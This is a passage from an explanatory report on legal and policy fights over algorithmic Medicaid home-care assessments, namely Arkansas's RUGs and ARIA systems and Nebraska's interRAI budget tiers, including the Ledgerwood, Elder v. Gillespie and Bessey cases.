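DHS argued that it had substantially complied and that the plaintiffs had known about the rule anyway. But people should be able to tell from a notice whether they need to read the full packet, and this one gave recipients no reason to think their hours were at stake, even though they could have found the formula by reading the whole packet. The justices agreed with Griffen that the plaintiffs would probably win on this point.

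The justices also rejected the argument that the seven should have exhausted their remedies by using the department's own appeals before going to court. They held that a person need not do this when she would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime. They added that the Act lets people ask a court to rule on the validity of a regulation even if they have not first asked the agency. The errors with diabetes and cerebral palsy played no part in the decision, although two of the plaintiffs have cerebral palsy.

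### The statewide injunction

When the case returned to Griffen, both sides asked him to decide it without a trial. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services (DHS), he ruled on May 14, 2018, that the agency had not complied with the notice requirements and that the notice had not referred to "the specific nature and significance" of the change. This time his order covered every recipient in the state.

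The injunction permanently barred DHS from using RUGs "unless or until" it had properly adopted the rule. The Associated Press (2018) reported the next day that the ban would last until DHS announced rules under state law. Nothing in the order's reported terms required DHS to restore the hours that people had lost since 2016.

DHS responded within days by adopting an emergency rule that used the same RUGs method Griffen had just barred. State law allows an agency to skip the usual notice if it finds an "imminent peril to the public health, safety, or welfare" or needs to comply with federal law. Lawmakers must approve such a rule, which can last no more than 120 days. A legislative panel approved this one on May 17, and it took effect the next day.

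Legal Aid went back to court, and Griffen suspended the emergency rule on May 21. He said recipients would otherwise probably lose hours before they could comment, as Davis reported in *Judge* (2018). Two days later he held a four-hour hearing on whether DHS had defied him.

The department argued that the injunction had created the emergency. Its officials said that the federal waiver required the algorithm, so they could not admit new people or carry out annual assessments without it. But Rose Naff, the DHS official who had signed the justification for the rule, testified that she knew of no facts establishing an imminent peril. She also said that the department would not lose federal money for people already in the program. Mark White, a deputy division director, knew of no request to CMS to use a different tool. Davis reports in *DHS found in contempt over rule changes* that Griffen called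 the situation "a manufactured emergency" and found DHS in contempt of court.

In a written order on June 25, he required the department to publish figures on the assessments it had failed to make and to give De Liban the names of the people affected. He also referred several DHS lawyers to the committee that disciplines attorneys in Arkansas.

### The freeze and the email from CMS

With RUGs barred and no other method in place, DHS stopped awarding hours. A spokesperson told the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette that 870 applications were waiting and 1,360 participants were due for an annual assessment by June 11. By October the backlog had grown to almost 2,400 applications and more than 2,800 overdue assessments. The delay meant that the formula could not reduce the hours of people already in the program, but new applicants had to wait.

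De Liban said that DHS could end the freeze at any time by letting nurses set the hours again. DHS asked CMS about this, and George Failla, a deputy director of the CMS division for long-term services, replied by email on June 12. He said that CMS had not approved any alternative to the algorithm and "would not approve a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", so Arkansas could not let nurses decide.

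De Liban replied that the state had sent CMS a "very short and slanted" letter, and that it was unclear whether Failla knew all the facts. He said that federal regulations did not require an algorithm, and that DHS nurses had used their discretion alongside an electronic assessment before 2016. Arizona's use of professional judgment partly supports his argument, but case managers there had to stay within set ranges, whereas Arkansas nurses had been free to award any number of hours up to the program's limit.

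The email is the best evidence for the department's position because it comes from the agency that had to approve the waiver. But Failla left open whether CMS would accept another objective method, so the email does not show that RUGs was the only possible formula. It also arrived three weeks after the contempt hearing, in answer to a question DHS could have asked before it declared an emergency.

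Part of the delay was unavoidable once Griffen had ruled, because public notice and comment take time. In May, DHS expected a permanent rule to be in effect by September. It dropped that plan after the contempt hearing, citing Griffen's "statements" there, and on June 11 asked him whether it could start again.

### RUGs returns

DHS eventually held five public hearings around the state and accepted comments on the new rule, which took effect on October 1, 2018. Griffen found that the department had adopted it properly, and on October 8 he lifted the injunction. From then on, DHS could lawfully use RUGs for anyone in the program, including the seven people who had sued. It did so for about three months, until it introduced a different method in January 2019.

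DHS had meanwhile appealed the injunction. On April 11, 2019, in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019), the Arkansas Supreme Court dismissed the appeal as moot because there was no longer an injunction to overturn. DHS wanted the justices to rule anyway on how closely an agency must follow the notice requirements to be in "substantial compliance". They declined, observing that the department would face this problem again only if it failed to comply again. In 2017 they had found only that the plaintiffs were likely to win, so Griffen's ruling is the only final decision that the 2015 notice was defective.

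A week later, in *Ark. Dep't of Human Servs. v. Ledgerwood* (2019), the Arkansas Supreme Court overturned the contempt finding by five votes to two. Justice Shawn Womack reasoned that a court can punish someone only for disobeying what an order expressly says. Griffen had barred RUGs until DHS "properly promulgated" a rule. The Administrative Procedure Act allows emergency rulemaking, and DHS had followed its steps by giving written reasons and getting lawmakers' approval. Womack wrote that even if Griffen thought those reasons were poor, that was not a basis for contempt.

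Chief Justice John Dan Kemp, who had written the unanimous 2017 opinion, dissented, joined by Justice Jo Hart. He saw the question as whether DHS should have used the emergency procedure at all. Citing Naff's testimony, he concluded that the department had evaded the injunction "by running to the legislature". De Liban agreed with the dissent, and a DHS spokesperson called the majority's decision "the right one", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Justices overturn contempt of court*.

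Womack's reading of the injunction is persuasive, because Griffen could have ruled out an emergency rule but did not. Kemp has the stronger case on the facts, since the official who certified the emergency could not say what the emergency was. The majority treated the department's written explanation and the lawmakers' approval as sufficient, without examining those facts itself. It dismissed as moot the separate dispute over Griffen's suspension of the emergency rule.

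## What replaced the algorithm, and the same tools in Nebraska

In January 2019, DHS dropped both ArPath and RUGs from ARChoices. Under the new system, Optum, a private contractor, assesses people with a different questionnaire, the Arkansas Independent Assessment (ARIA), and each person has a yearly spending limit. The new way of calculating hours is much easier to follow than RUGs. But within months, most of the people who called Legal Aid about the new assessment stood to lose all their care.

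### How the new system sets hours

AFMC's *ARChoices In Home Care* (2019), a training presentation for care providers, describes how a person gets into the program:

1. A county office checks the applicant's finances and refers her for an assessment.
2. An Optum nurse visits her and completes ARIA. An algorithm sorts her into a tier based on the answers.
3. The state's Office of Long-Term Care decides whether she needs enough help to qualify.
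4. If she does, a DHS nurse visits her at home and writes a care plan, which has to fit within her budget.

The hours in the plan come from the Task and Hour Standards, which the Arkansas Department of Human Services calls its "written methodology" for working out how much care is reasonable and medically necessary. The method starts from the minutes of help a person needs with each task. The minutes in this example are invented:

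| Task | Minutes each time | Times a week | Minutes a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bathing | 30 | 7 | 210 |
| Dressing | 15 | 14 | 210 |
| Using the toilet | 10 | 35 | 350 |
| Preparing meals | 20 | 21 | 420 |
| Cleaning and laundry | 125 | 2 | 250 |

The total is 1,440 minutes, or 24 hours, a week. If this woman thinks ten minutes is too little for a trip to the toilet, she can argue that at a hearing, whereas under RUGs she had nothing so specific to dispute.

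The spending limit can still reduce her hours. In late 2018, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that DHS was proposing three yearly caps. People who needed total or extensive help with moving around, eating and using the toilet would get up to $30,000 of care. Those who needed that much help with only two of the three would get up to $20,000, and everyone else who qualified would get up to $5,000. Anyone already above $30,000 would keep the same level of care in 2019 and 95 percent of it in 2020.

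It is unclear whether DHS adopted exactly these amounts. AFMC's slides describe the same three levels, called Intensive, Intermediate and Preventative, but give no dollar figures. The current caps date from 2021, according to *Updates from Aging & Adult Services*, a presentation by DHS officials Hill and Inman (2025).

The proposed caps were low compared with what some people had been getting. At the $18 an hour that DHS proposed for personal care in 2015, 56 hours a week costs about $52,000 a year. The highest cap would pay for about 32 hours a week, the middle one for 21 and the lowest for 5. But the caps apply only to waiver services, and recipients can also get personal care, an ordinary Medicaid service that the state limits to 64 hours a month for adults.

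The woman in the example needs 104 hours a month. If 64 of them are personal care, the other 40 cost $8,640 a year, which is within the Intermediate cap. Under the Preventative cap she would get only about 87 hours a month, or 20 a week, no matter how long her tasks take. A single score can still lower her cap from $20,000 to $5,000. She is Intermediate if she needs extensive help with both moving around and using the toilet, but Preventative if the assessment records either need as "limited".

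### Who wrote the new rules

The caps were part of a state plan to slow the growth of Medicaid spending by $835 million over four years. In 2016, the Arkansas Health Care Association, which represents nursing homes, promised Governor Asa Hutchinson $250 million in savings over five years to keep the state from bringing in managed-care companies. Starting in March 2018, the association and its consultants exchanged drafts of the ARChoices changes with DHS. The public first saw the proposal on October 8, the day Griffen lifted his injunction against RUGs.

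The Arkansas director of AARP, which represents older Americans, said the association had every right to take part, but that apparently no one else had taken part. DHS answered that it had made all the policy decisions itself, including the size of the caps, and had met with care providers that spring and summer. The association's director said it was a misconception that her members wanted to take business from other providers. Still, nursing homes stood to gain if the caps made it impossible for some people to stay at home.

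DHS made some changes after the public comments, such as dropping a ban on home-care employees looking after their own relatives. Legal Aid's challenges had by then protected Tammy Dobbs's hours. She learned of the plan from her lawyer about a month before it went to lawmakers for approval. She worried that under the caps she would have to schedule bathing and eating "just right" or go without some of them.

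### Losing eligibility

A person qualifies for ARChoices by meeting any one of three tests. The first is needing extensive help with at least one of moving around, eating and using the toilet, or limited help with at least two. The second is having dementia that requires substantial supervision, and the third is having a life-threatening condition that a medical professional has to check every day. Someone who needs extensive help with only one of the three tasks, and meets neither of the other tests, gets no care if the assessment lists that help as "limited".

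According to De Liban's account in *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, the new system found 30 percent of recipients entirely ineligible, which would be more than 2,600 people in a program of about 8,800. The account gives no source or time period for the figure. Some of these people later got back into the program.

DHS may not have had a figure of its own. In *ARChoices Update*, an October 2019 email to supporters, De Liban (2019) complained that the department was not consistently tracking how many people it cut off after reviewing their assessments, how many were in each budget level, or how many had gained or lost hours. More than 85 people had called Legal Aid in nine months, and Legal Aid had mostly succeeded in getting them new assessments, which then qualified them for care. These results suggest that many of the first assessments were wrong, although people who seek a lawyer are not typical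 of everyone the state turned down.

ARChoices had an eligibility test before 2019 too, so having a cutoff does not explain why so many people failed. De Liban blamed the questionnaire. He wrote that ARIA was Minnesota's MnCHOICES under another name and that nobody had validated it, so the result could depend on who entered the answers. His evidence was a newspaper investigation in Minnesota, and he cited no test of the tool in Arkansas.

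### Elder v. Gillespie

Legal Aid argued that under the new system DHS was still cutting people's care while their appeals were pending, even when they had appealed within the ten-day limit. Ginger Elder sued in May 2019, and two other recipients, Jacquelyn Dearmore and Benjamin Taylor, joined her in 2020. The federal court's order in *Elder v. Gillespie* sets out what they alleged:

| Plaintiff | Care before | Care after | Period of the cut |
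|---|---|---|---|
| Ginger Elder | About 30 hours a week | None | March 25 to May 26, 2019 |
| Jacquelyn Dearmore | 143 hours a month | 103 hours a month | December 1, 2019 to March 3, 2020 |
| Benjamin Taylor | 137 hours a month | 86.75 hours a month | March 1 to May 20, 2020 |

Elder, a 73-year-old former teacher who depended on oxygen, had done well under RUGs. DHS raised her hours in 2016, 2017 and 2018. After an Optum assessment in January 2019, DHS decided she no longer qualified. She appealed two days before DHS issued the official notice. DHS had her appeal letter by March 25 but ended her care that day. It later withdrew the decision and gave her about 30 hours a week again.

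Dearmore's notice did not mention that her hours were going down. Taylor said he received no notice and no information about his budget. His new total is almost exactly what the Preventative cap allows in the example above, and DHS also took away his home-delivered meals, which count toward the cap. This suggests that the spending limit determined his hours, though the order does not give his budget level. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, he said he fell and cracked a rib while his hours were reduced.

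According to the plaintiffs, DHS computers automatically cut a person's care by the tenth day after the notice. To stop the cut, the appeals office had to alert other units, which took three to eleven days. Staff then had to enter information by hand and notify the care agency, which took at least three more working days. Even someone who appealed promptly could therefore lose care before DHS had processed the appeal. For almost two years, the division that ran the program assigned nobody to check whether appeals had arrived on time.

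Legal Aid had found about 30 people this happened to. DHS replied that 30 interruptions in four years amounted to a 1 percent chance, and that they were accidents at worst. But those 30 people had lawyers who contacted the department, so there may well have been others.

The plaintiffs wanted damages as well as a better process. They were unlikely to get damages from the state itself, so they also sued Gillespie and other senior officials personally. The officials claimed qualified immunity, which protects government employees from paying damages unless they violated a right that was already clearly established.

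Judge Kristine Baker refused to dismiss the case on March 31, 2021 (some accounts mistakenly say March 2022). She held that the rights to adequate notice and to continued care during an appeal were clearly established. The plaintiffs had cited the 2016 ruling for Ethel Jacobs, which made it harder for officials to claim later that they did not know the law. They had also cited an October 2018 email in which Mark White, one of the officials, warned that officials could be personally liable for defective notices.

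Baker had to assume at this stage that the plaintiffs' account was true, and the case never went to trial. The officials appealed, and a panel of the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, upheld her decision in December 2022. The following July, Baker approved the $460,000 settlement, which gave each plaintiff $120,000 and Legal Aid $100,000, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case*.

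DHS also agreed to rewrite its notices and extend the time to appeal from 30 days to 35. Anyone who appeals on time now keeps their care without having to tick a box, unless they opt out. The department must meet with Legal Aid at least once a quarter and report how many timely appeals it receives. None of these terms required DHS to change ARIA, the minutes per task or the caps.

### Arkansas in 2025 and 2026

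In October 2025, Hill and Inman announced that the state would stop using ARIA to decide who needs ordinary personal care. A nurse from the agency that provides the care would assess people instead. But ARChoices recipients would continue "business as usual" with ARIA and a DHS nurse, even for the personal care in their plans.

DHS first planned to make the change on April 1, 2026, and expected it to save about $6.2 million a year (Hill, 2025, *Updates to the Personal Care and Arkansas Independent Assessment Provider Manuals*). In June 2026, DHS's *Notice of Rule Making* proposed a revised version for September 1, with expected savings of $2.2 million in the first year. Optum would keep a smaller role, checking insurance claims for a diagnosis that could explain the need for help. It is not clear whether the rule took effect on September 1.

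The department made the change because federal rules do not require a standardized tool for ordinary personal care. The change restores some of the professional judgment that DHS removed from home care in 2016, but the nurse will now work for a company that earns more when she finds more need. Another contractor will still have to authorize the care.

The same notice adds instructions for ARChoices to the ARIA manual. DHS had been using ARIA for the program for more than seven years when it acknowledged that these procedures were "already in practice" but missing from the manual.

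DHS is also reconsidering the spending caps. Hill and Inman said budgets under the waiver fall "significantly short of actual institutional spending", which makes it harder for people to stay at home. They proposed matching the caps to the current cost of institutional care. Advocates and care providers had warned in 2018 that the caps would push people into nursing homes, and DHS now seems to share at least part of that concern.

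### Nebraska's new assessment

On July 1, 2025, Nebraska adopted interRAI tools for people with developmental disabilities. It had used other interRAI assessments since 2021 for elderly people and people with physical disabilities or brain injuries. The new questionnaires, one for adults and one for children, differ from the home-care questionnaire behind ArPath, but they also sort people into weighted groups. Nebraska uses the weight to assign each person a budget tier, which sets the money available for their care each year rather than their weekly hours.

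Unlike Arkansas, Nebraska has published detailed results. By May 2026 it had reassessed 4,570 people, according to the Nebraska Department of Health and Human Services' *Implementation and Use of Assessment Tools for Developmental Disability Waiver Participants Report* (2026). Of these, 2,433 stayed in the same tier, 1,105 moved up and 785 moved down. In Arkansas, by contrast, slightly more people had lost hours than gained them. Flatwater Free Press' *Benefits slashed* reports that 717 more Nebraskans had gained access to services since the switch, which came with a push to clear a decades-old waiting list.

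According to figures from the Department of Health and Human Services (DHHS), 17 percent of reassessments now lead to a lower tier, compared with about 10 percent from 2018 to 2024. Because everyone is now assessed every year, the number of cuts has also risen, from about 258 a year to 785 in eleven months. These figures are hard to reconcile with DHHS's conclusion that the new assessment does not produce "materially different outcomes" from the old one.

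DHHS has a reasonable explanation for part of this. Under the old system, a person's care team decided whether to request a new assessment and had little reason to do so if the person's needs had fallen, so some of the old budgets were probably out of date. But this doesn't show that the new tiers are right, and appeals have done little to test them. Nebraska Public Media's *Developmental disability advocates seek fresh takes on policy* (2026) reports that families had filed 230 appeals by May 2026 and won none.

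### The Bessey lawsuit

Nicholas Bessey, a man with developmental disabilities, lost one of those appeals. His yearly budget fell from about $194,000 to $126,000. The notice gave no dollar amount and said his level "has not changed", according to Legal Aid of Nebraska's *First Amended Petition for Review of an Administrative Agency Decision* (2026), filed in a state court in Lincoln.

At his hearing, his side pointed to several wrong answers in the assessment, including those about his medications, health conditions and need for help preparing meals. DHHS upheld the cut because he had not shown that correcting any of them would change his funding. But the petition alleges that the department has never disclosed how it turns answers into tiers, and that its witnesses refused to identify the factors behind his budget. If so, he had no way to show what DHHS required. In Arkansas, by contrast,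 Fries could work out Jacobs's group by hand from the published rules.

De Liban is now president of TechTonic Justice, an advocacy group that brought the suit with Legal Aid of Nebraska, Nebraska Appleseed and the National Health Law Program. In Legal Aid of Nebraska's press release *Nebraskan with disabilities backed by four nonprofits sues state* (2026), he said that people lose health care everywhere such technologies are used. Some Nebraskans did, but he did not mention that a larger number moved to a higher tier.

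Bessey's claims combine those of the two main Arkansas cases. Like Jacobs, he argues that his notice was inadequate and that the state has no ascertainable standards. Jacobs lost the claim about standards, but RUGs was a fixed set of written rules, while Bessey says Nebraska's criteria do not appear in any regulation or public guidance. Like Ledgerwood, he argues that the state skipped the required rulemaking. He also relies on a Nebraska law requiring funding to come from an "objective assessment process", and says nobody can call a process objective without knowing its criteria.

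He wants the court to bar DHHS from using the system until it adopts proper rules, and to restore the services that others have lost. He also asks it to ensure that people whose funding went up do not lose out if he wins. There is no public sign of a ruling so far. To comply with a 2026 state law, DHHS has written manuals for its assessors, which cover scoring.

### Alleged errors and the outside review

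In September 2026, Carol Salber and Tori Sorensen, mental health professionals whose own children are in the system, told a state advisory committee that Nebraska had made errors when it copied interRAI's table of weights. They said a typo could cost one person nearly $68,000 and mistakenly give another the same amount (Bamer, 2026, *Mental health professionals highlight errors in Nebraska assessment for developmentally disabled*). Bessey's cut was about that size, though nothing shows that a typo caused it. DHHS said it would look into their concerns. It should be able to confirm or rule out copying errors quickly by comparing the two tables.

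Parents also complained that their children got less money because they lived with their families. Nancy Enstrom, 74, who cares for her 51-year-old daughter at home, said officials had told her that her daughter would be in a higher tier if she lived elsewhere. The budget method may be designed this way because unpaid help reduces the paid care a person needs. But it also penalizes families for providing care that would cost the state far more in an institution.

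DHHS had already agreed to an outside review, and on August 18 it named the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal to carry it out (Dunker, 2026, *Nebraska HHS hires consultant to review disability assessment tool*). The next day, advocates and four state lawmakers called for a pause in the cuts until the review was finished (Gonzalez, 2026, *Advocates of Nebraska’s ‘most vulnerable’ call on Pillen to pause funding cuts*). By the end of the month, DHHS had announced that it would invite competing bids (Adams, 2026, *Nebraska DHHS announces a Request for Proposals in light of concerns*).

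Tony Green, who runs the responsible DHHS division, does not expect the results before spring 2027. He refused to pause the cuts in the meantime because the department would still have to pay for the increases. In October, the Disability Alliance of Nebraska asked Governor Jim Pillen to replace two top health officials, according to *Nebraska disability advocates call for major change to DHHS over assessment frustrations* (Reyes, 2026).
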